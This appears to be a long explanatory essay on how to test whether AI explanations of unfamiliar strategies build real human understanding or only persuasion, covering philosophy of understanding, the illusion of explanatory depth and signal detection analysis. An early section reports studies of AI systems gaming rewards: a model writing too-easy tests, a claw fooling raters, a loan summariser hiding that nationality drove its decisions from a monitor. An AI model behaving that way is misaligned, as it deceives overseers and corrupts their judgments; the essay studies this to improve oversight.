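# Testing whether AI explanations of unfamiliar strategies produce real human understanding

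## What has to be tested when an AI explains a strategy no one has used before?

AI systems sometimes find new strategies for playing a game, scheduling work or running an experiment, and language models can describe these strategies in clear and confident prose. A person who reads the description and agrees with it may have learned how the strategy works or may just have come to like it. An explanation *informs* people if it makes them better at telling good strategies from bad ones or at acting well, and *persuades* them if it makes them more willing to accept the strategy. The same text can do both. Because readers agree in either case, telling the two apart takes an experiment, usually one that gives readers a task they can't solve just by agreeing.

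### What makes a strategy unfamiliar

A strategy is a rule or plan for choosing actions across many situations, so it covers more than a single move. The best-known surprise from an AI system was a move. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn from a young age to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The following year, the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals with a strategy that included overbets, which are bets much larger than the pot. It sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars where a professional might have bet 100.

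In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of such surprises, Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, explains why top players had ignored overbets for so long. Weak players also bet everything for no reason, so good players saw overbetting as a sign of bad play. Brown adds that overbets work only "in the right spots, with the right balance of hands". A player who learned from the match only that huge bets win would not know when to make them, and would lose money by copying the move.

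A strategy is unfamiliar when the people judging it did not know it and would not easily have found it. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the judges, and it fades over time. Overbets, for example, are much more popular in high-stakes poker now than they were in 2017.

### Why people have to judge before the results are in

Poker players can see whether they won or lost without understanding an overbet, but many of the tasks people now give to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have no such measure of success. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an agent's mistakes can have serious consequences or be impossible to undo, and checking its outputs does not reliably catch them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at set points during a task, chosen by how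 risky and how reversible an action is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where the agent asks only after an irreversible step.

Results can also mislead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. Through ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured results rose, but its code did badly on thorough tests the researchers had kept aside. Their remedy is to have an overseer reward each step for how useful it seems likely to be, before anyone sees the outcome.

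That remedy also keeps the agent from learning strategies whose point the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues think such an agent would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's famous move. They write that when an agent does something incomprehensible, its strategy may be good and new to people, or it may be bad and the reward may have measured the wrong thing. A human overseer may not know which. Inspecting the steps one at a time does not help either. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up, sketches a medical system in which each test order is defensible on its own but the pattern of orders games a metric.

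### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

An AI's explanation of its own strategy may be wrong even if people find it convincing. Developers train language models partly on human approval, by having people rate outputs and making the highly rated kinds more frequent. This rewards whatever people accept, and people can't always recognise the truth, so some of this training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

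A 2017 robot experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, shows the gap without any words involved. People watched pairs of video clips of a robotic claw and picked the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues that the raters could use to check the claw's position.

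Prose leaves more room for this than a camera angle does. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. In the data they built, the applicant's nationality determined the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that such a thin margin needed careful consideration. Both versions read like sober bank prose, and neither hints that nationality made the difference.

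Two experiments tested how well people judge arguments that may defend either a right or a wrong answer. In each, a model was given an answer to defend, right in some sessions and wrong in others, and people's accuracy was measured before and after. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

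Average accuracy stayed flat even though many people changed their answers. When people in the COVID-19 study began with the wrong answer and the model argued for the right one, 74.7% of them ended up right. When they began with the right answer and the model argued for the wrong one, 50.7% gave it up. So arguing for the truth had some advantage, unless people who start out right are harder to persuade because they know more. But more people had started out right, and more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. Both studies concern true-or-false claims, which are simpler than strategies. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but Carro and colleagues used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and their readers did no better.

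Approval alone shows very little about whether the approver understands. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person whose only job is to approve or reject can do it without understanding anything. Several coding agents already ask users to allow or deny commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available.

### How it works, and why the system chose it

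In an invented example, a repair shop uses an AI system to schedule its five mechanics, and the schedule leaves the fastest, Rosa, idle each morning. When the owner asks why, the system answers that delivery vans break down unpredictably on their morning rounds, that the shop has promised to return every van within two hours, and that only Rosa works fast enough to keep the promise. A mechanic who has started an ordinary repair cannot leave it half done, so Rosa waits for vans until the rounds end at noon and repairs ordinary cars in the afternoon.

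All of that concerns how the strategy works in the world, which the owner can check against the shop's logbook. It doesn't explain why the system chose this schedule. Suppose its developers scored it on late vans but not on wages. Idle time then carried no penalty in training, and the system would keep Rosa waiting all month for the sake of one van. An owner could fully understand the explanation about the vans without suspecting this, while a programmer who knows the scoring by heart may have no idea whether anyone can mend a van in two hours.

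The same distinction appears in real cases. Poker players can learn what an overbet does to an opponent without knowing how Libratus arrived at it. A reader of the loan summaries could verify every figure and still be wrong about what drove the decision. A system's own account of how it reached a decision deserves particular caution. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the models themselves have little insight into why they sometimes perform well and sometimes do not.

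*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses the distinction mathematically for tasks where a model sorts cases into classes. For a case *X*, let *f(X)* be the right answer and *g(X)* the model's answer. The model errs wherever *f(X)* ≠ *g(X)*. A person can have a good or bad idea of *f*, of *g*, and of where the two differ. Every quantitative behavioural measure of understanding that Chen and colleagues know of concerns one of these three.

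Their main result is that an explanation derived from *g*, as most explanations of a model are, can improve a person's idea of *g* but not of *f* or of the model's errors, unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. To find a mistake, the reader has to compare the explanation with something else. The shop's owner can do this if she remembers that vans never come in on Mondays, but a stranger to the shop can't. A language model's explanation may also contain facts about the world, in which case the theorem doesn't cover it, but a reader who can't check those facts is hardly better off. When no one has used a strategy before, people have little of the relevant knowledge.

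### Three tests

Researchers can ask people to predict what a strategy will do, apply it, or say when it will fail. Each kind of question is easy to write for the repair shop, and for each it helps to imagine how the owner would answer if the explanation had impressed them but they had taken in little more than its conclusion.

To test prediction, a researcher could ask what Rosa will be doing at 8:30 if a van comes in at 8:20. The correct answer is that she will be repairing the van. An owner who has been persuaded by the explanation but doesn't understand it will say she is idle, because the schedule leaves her idle in the mornings. The researcher can mark the answer just by running the scheduling system. The question therefore measures knowledge of what the system does, and someone could answer it correctly even if the schedule were terrible.

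In the second test, the researcher takes away the AI and its explanation and asks the owner to write a schedule for another shop. This shop repairs taxis, which come in between two and five, when the drivers change shifts, and it makes the same two-hour promise. An owner who understood the first schedule keeps the fastest mechanic free in the afternoon. An owner who was only persuaded copies what the AI did, so the fastest mechanic is idle all morning and busy repairing a gearbox when the first taxi arrives. Researchers have given chess grandmasters a broadly similar test, using ideas drawn from the program AlphaZero.

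The third question concerns a failure condition, a circumstance in which a strategy that usually works gives a bad result. Suppose the delivery firm closes for two weeks in August and nobody has told the scheduling system. The owner should not follow the schedule, because there are no vans to wait for and Rosa's mornings would be wasted. The persuaded owner would follow it anyway, since the explanation is as convincing in August as it was in July. Lumbroso would build this kind of question into the record of delegated work by requiring, for every consequential choice, the condition under which that choice would have been different, stated so that a third party can test it. In the shop, that condition is whether the vans are coming. A fluent paragraph about resilience and keeping one's best people in reserve would include no such condition and would apply equally to a shop that gets no deliveries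 by van.

People can pass one test and fail another. An owner who memorises "idle unless a van comes in" will predict the schedule well but may still not know what to do about taxis. People can also answer correctly by guessing or because they already knew the answer, and experimenters have a few standard methods to allow for that. A *held-out case* is one that appeared neither in the explanation nor in practice, so nobody can answer it from memory. Kim and colleagues propose using such cases to test whether a person has learned a concept from a machine. The person says whether the concept applies to a new example, and the researcher compares the answer with the machine's.

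A *baseline* is the score people get before reading the explanation, or by guessing, and their score afterwards has to be higher. If seven in ten owners would have sent Rosa to the van without the explanation, and seven in ten do so after reading it, the result doesn't show that the explanation helped.

A *control group* consists of comparable people who answer the same questions without the explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction. A quarter of them, the control group, saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation of it written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The neutral explanations made people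 follow the AI significantly more often than the control group did. Across the explanation groups, much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

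## What counts as understanding a strategy?

The questions about the van, the taxis and the August closure depend on an assumption about what an owner who understood the schedule could do. Philosophers still disagree about what understanding is, and researchers who based their tests on different accounts would ask the owner different questions and might pass different people.

### Being told that a strategy works

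Suppose the owner has an accountant she rightly trusts, who has seen the same scheduling system used in forty other shops and tells her that it cuts the number of late vans. Philosophers call this learning by *testimony*. The owner now knows that the schedule works, but she doesn't know why it works and wouldn't know what to do about the taxis.

Philosophers dispute whether testimony can give someone understanding as well as knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out both sides. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to listener the way knowledge does. A teacher may explain diabetes well without the class coming to understand it as the teacher does. Stephen Grimm answers with an easier case. If you arrive late and say "traffic", the person waiting understands at once why.

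Someone who is told that traffic caused a delay understands why the delay happened. Bradford Skow argues that someone who learns that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid knows the cause, but doesn't understand why the paper turned red unless they also see how acid does it. Both examples are convincing, probably because everyone already knows what traffic does to a journey, while fewer people know how acid changes litmus paper. An unfamiliar strategy is usually more like the litmus paper, because people who have never used it lack the background that would make one sentence enough.

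The difference also matters if the source loses credibility. Suppose the owner hears that her accountant takes a commission from the software company. She no longer has a reason to believe in the schedule if she was relying only on the accountant's word, but if she understands about the vans, she can check the logbook. To tell these two owners apart, a tester has to ask a question that the owner can't answer by repeating what the accountant told her.

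### What each account would have a tester measure

Alison Hills's 2016 paper *Understanding Why* ties understanding why something is so to the ability to explain it, explain similar cases, and draw the right conclusion when given the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of someone who accepts that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but who has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. This person knows the correct reason but lacks these abilities.

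A tester who followed Hills would question the owner in both directions. With the taxis, she has to go from the reason to a schedule. The tester could also give her a schedule and ask for the reason. For instance, if a third shop keeps its fastest mechanic free only on Saturdays, what is the probable reason? Other philosophers, including Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, also stress new cases. For example, a car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

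For James Woodward, a good explanation shows what the outcome depends on, so it lets people answer what Woodward (1997) calls "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* formally describes an explanation as a true generalisation *E* = *f(C)*, where *C* is the cause and *E* the outcome, combined with the actual value of *C*. The same function gives the outcome for other values of *C*. The function is causal only if changing *C*, without affecting *E* in any other way, would change *E* as *f* predicts.

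Many good predictors fail this condition. Woodward, in *Explanation*, discusses the barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, though moving the needle cannot cause a storm. Suppose the radio in the repair shop plays the same programme every morning until noon. A mechanic who expects Rosa to be idle whenever the programme is on will nearly always be right, but switching off the radio would not put her to work. To detect this kind of error, a tester would ask what should happen if the shop promised to return vans within a day instead of two hours. Rosa would no longer need to wait, because any of the mechanics could finish the car they were working on and still repair the van in time.

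The tester also has to decide whether to ask what would make more vans late or what would change the schedule the system produces, since an owner may be able to answer only one of these questions.

On Woodward's approach, understanding a strategy also includes knowing when it fails. A spring pulls back with a force *F* = −*kX*, where *X* is how far someone has stretched it and *k* is its stiffness, but a spring stretched too far breaks. Every generalisation of this kind holds over some range of changes. The schedule works only while the vans keep coming, so an owner who can't say what happens in August is missing part of what the schedule depends on.

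Catherine Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, defends explanations that are not quite true. One of her examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas but leaves out the attraction between molecules. Physicists can add terms to account for this attraction, and can keep adding terms to make the equation as precise as they like. Elgin argues that at low pressure the simpler law gives a better understanding, because the extra terms would draw attention to things that make no difference there. In her view, people have reason to simplify because some patterns show up only when they ignore the details, and not just because their minds are limited.

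This matters for any AI strategy that covers thousands of situations, because an explanation short enough to read will leave things out and probably distort others. A tester who insisted on literal truth would have to reject every such explanation. If the owner says that vans never break down after their rounds, when about one a month does, Elgin's view gives no reason to mark her down. But Elgin requires people to know how a simplification works, including what it assumes and which conclusions it supports. The tester should therefore check that the owner doesn't rely on her simplification where it fails, for instance by promising a customer that Rosa will be available every afternoon.

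### Four hard cases

A foreman might always keep the right mechanic free but be unable to explain how he decides. The usual example in philosophy is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to give reasons, which knowledge doesn't always involve, while Grimm thinks people can understand things they can't put into words.

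Woodward's questions are useful here because the foreman can answer them without words. Suppose the owner changes the promise from two hours to a day. If the foreman gives Rosa an ordinary repair the next morning, his decisions depend on the right thing even though he can't name it. If he leaves her idle, he was following a habit. A test that asked only for written explanations would fail him in both cases, and it would also fail the participants in some experiments who followed a machine's strategy without being able to state it. Still, he can't teach the strategy by describing it, and nobody can check his reasons, which would matter a good deal if his job were to approve schedules for other shops.

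The opposite case is a poker commentator who explains well when an overbet makes sense but loses money at the table. The abilities Hills describes are mostly for reasoning and explaining, and the commentator may have all of them but lack the speed or nerve to play well. A fair test would be to describe a hand on paper and give her an hour to choose a bet. If she chooses correctly, she understands the strategy but executes it badly. Otherwise, she can talk about balance but can't apply it to a particular hand.

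Hills, Woodward and Elgin would all say that a manager who has only memorised the explanation of the schedule doesn't understand it, but a tester would find this hard to detect. The manager can recite the reasons, perhaps in his own words, and answer any what-if question that the explanation covered. A longer explanation gives him more answers to memorise, so it may raise his score without improving his understanding. The tester can catch him with the taxi question only if the explanation didn't mention taxis or anything much like them.

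The owner who thinks vans never break down after their rounds has an account that is simple, slightly false and good at predicting, and so does the radio mechanic. Their predictions differ when the delivery firm moves its rounds to the afternoon. She changes the hours when she expects Rosa to be free, while he still expects to find Rosa idle in the morning. Some philosophers would say that only the true part of the owner's account gives her understanding and that the false part is merely convenient. A tester doesn't have to settle this, because the owner gives the same answers whether or not those philosophers are right.

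One correct answer of this kind could be luck, though. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*) construct a formula that is right at a few scattered points and wrong everywhere between them. They suggest requiring an explanation to hold for every change within some range around the actual values. For the shop, this means asking about promises of three, four and six hours as well as a full day.

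### Why one score cannot stand for all

These people show that several abilities can exist separately. The foreman can adapt the strategy but can't state it, and the reverse is true of the manager. The radio mechanic can predict the schedule but doesn't know what it depends on. Knowing the limits of a strategy is another ability. Someone who has only ever hung small weights on a spring may predict every stretch correctly and not know that the spring can break. Similarly, an owner might handle both vans and taxis well but never think to ask whether the vans are running this week.

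Hills's similar cases and Woodward's what-if questions overlap heavily, since the taxi shop is roughly the van shop with the arrival times changed. It seems reasonable to score them as one ability until an experiment finds people who can do one and not the other.

When people can have one of these abilities without another, a total score can hide which ones they have. Suppose a test has four questions on prediction, four on new cases and four on failure conditions. One owner answers the first eight correctly and misses all four on failure. Another gets three, three and two. Both score eight out of twelve, but the first would keep Rosa waiting every time the delivery firm closed, and the total wouldn't show this. A researcher who compares two explanations by their readers' totals could miss the same difference.

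A gain in one ability can also come with a loss in another. Hitchcock and Woodward write that "explanatory depth is not one-dimensional". Their example is a formula for the height of a plant, *Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*, where *X*₁ is water, *X*₂ is fertiliser and *U* is unknown sources of error. A theory of how plants grow would cover far more circumstances, such as a gardener pouring on a large part of the season's water on the last day, when the formula gives the wrong height. But the crude formula may be more accurate in ordinary conditions.

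A clerk with a thick file of old schedules could likewise predict better than the owner week after week, yet not know what to do when the taxis arrive. The clerk would score higher on prediction and the owner on transfer, so averaging the two scores would describe neither of them. Tests of proof comprehension in mathematics also use several kinds of question.

These abilities may vary together in most people, in which case a single short test could replace the rest. Researchers would first have to measure them separately to find out.

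### Are abilities only symptoms?

The most serious objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding, and that people can have them without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. He accepts that abilities are involved but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test a hypothesis. Emily Sullivan adds that even ordinary knowledge takes ability. To know that a traffic light is red, you must also be able to recognise when it is green. If she is right, abilities do not distinguish understanding from knowledge.

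Suppose the manager with the good memory has memorised the answers to ten thousand questions about repair shops, including shops for taxis. He will pass any test a researcher has time to give, but he seems to understand no more than when he had memorised one page.

The usual reply is that a tester can observe only what people do. People can report that they feel they understand, but de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes a similar worry from the philosopher J. D. Trout, that the sense of understanding may be an illusion. Although Trout and de Regt disagree about much else, the paper places both among those who identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. Even on Khalifa's own view, a researcher would have to ask people questions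 and judge their answers to find out whether they know the correct explanation.

Given this reply, the objector must either name a question that the manager would get wrong, which a tester could then add, or accept that no test could distinguish the manager from someone who understands. The reply does not prove that understanding consists of abilities. Abilities may be a tester's only evidence of understanding and still be distinct from it, just as a fever and a cough may be a doctor's only evidence of an infection.

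The objection still has some force because every test is finite. A researcher sees perhaps twenty answers and uses them to judge how a person will handle untested cases. That inference is sound only if the person worked the answers out. The manager who memorised ten thousand answers will fail on a question outside that set, possibly after he has approved a schedule. Testers therefore need cases that nobody could have prepared for. An unfamiliar strategy helps, since nobody has yet written the ten thousand questions and answers that he would have to memorise.

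## Why do agreement and confidence not show that an explanation informed?

Readers' answers about whether they understand a strategy and agree with it are poor evidence that an explanation worked, though they take only seconds to collect. People misjudge how well they understand mechanisms, and their agreement depends partly on their general tendency to say yes. Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed.

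### The feeling of understanding

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using a crossbow to show what a rating of 1, 4 or 7 meant, according to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

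People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after explaining them than before. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so general overconfidence doesn't account for the overestimate.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 240 people and six devices. People's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained. It also fell, from 3.99 to 3.45, for the five devices they had not explained. In a second experiment, a control group explained nothing and only copied out a description of a bedroom. Their ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37, about half the drop among people who had explained something. Part of the effect therefore comes from rating oneself twice, and some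 of the rest looks like a general loss of confidence. A person who lowers their rating has become more modest, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they had failed to understand.

The illusion also occurs with explanations of AI systems. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to imagine they were private lenders on a lending platform. A model predicted how likely each applicant was to default, and the explanation showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependents took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Participants could study 16 applications at a time, fetch new ones, and invent applicants to see what the model would predict for them.

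In the online version, 107 participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale five times during the study. Their average rating was 4.33 after they looked at predictions without explanations, and it rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations. It changed little after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and after they answered eight questions about what it would predict (4.63). When the researchers then showed them their results on those questions, the average dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

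Everyone who took this test had already seen the explanations, so the scores can't show whether the explanations taught people anything. But people who rated themselves above the middle of the scale answered only a third of the questions correctly.

Another 40 people did the study by video call with a moderator present. Writing an explanation was enough to lower their average self-rating from 4.60 to 3.95. It rose slightly during the test, although they answered an average of only 2.85 questions correctly, and fell to 3.73 when they saw their results. They spent about eleven minutes writing, compared with under seven for the online participants. Asking people to explain something back may do little to help them judge their own understanding if they can finish quickly.

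### Why explaining back exposes the gap

A person giving an explanation has to supply the steps, whereas a reader only has to find each one plausible. The owner of the repair shop can agree that Rosa waits because vans break down unpredictably. If the owner has to explain the schedule to a new mechanic, she must also say why somebody else can't stop working on a gearbox to deal with the van, and she may then notice that she doesn't know.

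Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons, summarised by Chromik and colleagues, why people don't notice sooner that they understand less than they think. People who can name the visible parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. They also overestimate how well they will remember what they have just seen. They have little practice in explaining complicated things and only a vague idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so it is much harder for them to tell whether they understand a system than whether they know a fact such as the capital of Peru.

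Asking people how a strategy works tests their understanding better than asking why they like it. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes the abstract of a study by Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues on government policies. People who had to explain in detail how a policy worked became less sure that they understood it, and their opinions became more moderate. People who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy showed neither change. Similarly, an owner asked "Why do you like this schedule?" can repeat whatever persuaded her, but she needs to know the mechanism to answer "How does leaving Rosa idle at nine get a van back on the road by eleven?"

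Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, propose that when people rate their understanding before and after explaining something, they judge a different kind of knowledge each time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a related point about the question "How does this work?" Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. If people hear the rating question that way, their high first ratings may be honest answers to an easier question. Even so, the ratings don't show a tester whether anyone knows the mechanism.

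People also seem to count other people's knowledge as partly their own. In experiments by Sloman and Rabb that Wilson describes, participants read about invented phenomena and claimed to understand them better when told that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to AI systems will strengthen this effect. The shop owner can ask the scheduling system about Rosa whenever she likes, so she may feel that she already knows the answers.

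An explanation is also not better just because people find it clear. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on what explanations stated and what they left open. The kinds of explanation people found easiest to understand were those whose stated content they grasped well but whose unstated content they misjudged. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people rated a transparent account of a model as more understandable than a breakdown of each factor's contribution, but they scored better on the comprehension test with the breakdown.

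Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to see how such misreadings arise. When an explanation of a model didn't cover what participants wanted to know, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and used it to infer an answer, without noticing. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct the error. The researchers then built a chat system that tells users which of their conclusions the explanation can't support, and why, then offers an explanation that can answer their question. In a study with 316 people, the system significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

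Demanding exercises can also make people's self-assessments more accurate. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed a physics video to 244 students. Those who then had to apply its content to new situations overestimated their understanding by 0.69 standard deviations less than those who only watched it. Students who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to overestimating their understanding.

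### Separating good judgment from readiness to agree

An explanation can increase agreement whether or not the AI's answer is right. Suppose 55% of readers accept a correct answer without an explanation and 70% accept it with one. The same style of explanation might also add 15 points to the acceptance of wrong answers, in which case readers have become more likely to agree but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

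*Signal detection theory*, which grew out of radar work in the mid-twentieth century, separates the two. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint mark on a screen is an aircraft. Reporting a real aircraft is a *hit*, and reporting an aircraft when the mark is only noise is a *false alarm*. An operator who reports every mark as an aircraft will never miss one, so a high hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. For people judging an AI, accepting a correct output is a hit and accepting an incorrect one is a false alarm.

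The theory assumes that each output gives the reader an impression of how right it looks. Correct outputs tend to look more right than incorrect ones, but impressions vary, so those for correct and incorrect outputs form overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts every output whose impression lies above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d-prime* and written *d′*. It measures *discrimination*, or how well the reader can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A reader who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms, but *d′* stays the same.

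Researchers calculate it from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0, *z*(0.84) ≈ 1 and *z*(0.16) ≈ −1. A reader who accepts 84% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones has a *d′* of about 2. A reader who accepts 84% of both has a *d′* of 0, because they are no more likely to accept a correct output than an incorrect one.

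The average of the same two numbers, [*z(H)* + *z(F)*] / 2, measures *acceptance bias*, a general readiness to say yes. It is zero for a reader with no bias and positive for one who tends to accept. Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the result the criterion.

How often people judge an AI's answers correctly depends on how good the AI is. If nine in ten of its answers are right, a reader who accepts everything judges 90% of them correctly without being able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

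### A worked example with exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

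The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the long text the model generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read a justification that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer. The acceptance rates come from Palod and colleagues, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

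| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

For the reasoning trace, for example, *z*(0.750) is 0.67 and *z*(0.540) is 0.10, and the difference is 0.57.

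Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the trace could tell them apart as well as people who read both sides. They accepted many more correct answers than the group that saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Even the summary meets the standard that Palod and colleagues set for the two-sided arguments, since its readers accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without an explanation.

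The paper also states that traces and justifications increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share fell from 47.3% with no explanation to 43.9% with the one-sided justification and 41.9% with the trace.

Reading the trace made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (a higher *d′*) but also more inclined to accept answers in general, while the two-sided arguments left this acceptance bias almost unchanged. If the trace readers had kept their *d′* but been as cautious as the two-sided group, they would have accepted about 68% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones, nearly the same as that group. In practice, people don't set their threshold for accepting an answer so precisely, so the two-sided arguments would be safer to show where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a correct one.

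These results come from few participants. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is nearly 5 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.18 for *d′* and about 0.26 for a difference in *d′* between two conditions. The trace and the two-sided arguments each beat the answer alone by about 0.4, which is less than two standard errors. Either improvement could therefore be chance, and the experiment can't show which is larger. Four times as many participants would halve these standard errors.

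Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones helped. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. They said yes most often to the one-sided justifications, even though a different model had written these after the AI had reached its answer. The traces had the highest *d′* despite getting the smallest share of yes answers.

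The published percentages imply that when people called a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Even so, a developer who kept only the explanations that users called helpful would be selecting for cases in which users barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

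### Explanations made to persuade

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues suggests that sober prose alone wouldn't solve the problem of people agreeing too readily. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate. The researchers had expected people to rely on the AI more and become less accurate as its explanations became more persuasive. But reliance was highest with the neutral wording and fell with the extremely persuasive wording, perhaps because people found the exaggeration suspicious. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive version.

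In that study, people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This difference was smaller among people who read explanations. About 31% of people who saw a neutral explanation or none did better than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read either persuasive version. That gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Explanations didn't change how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy.

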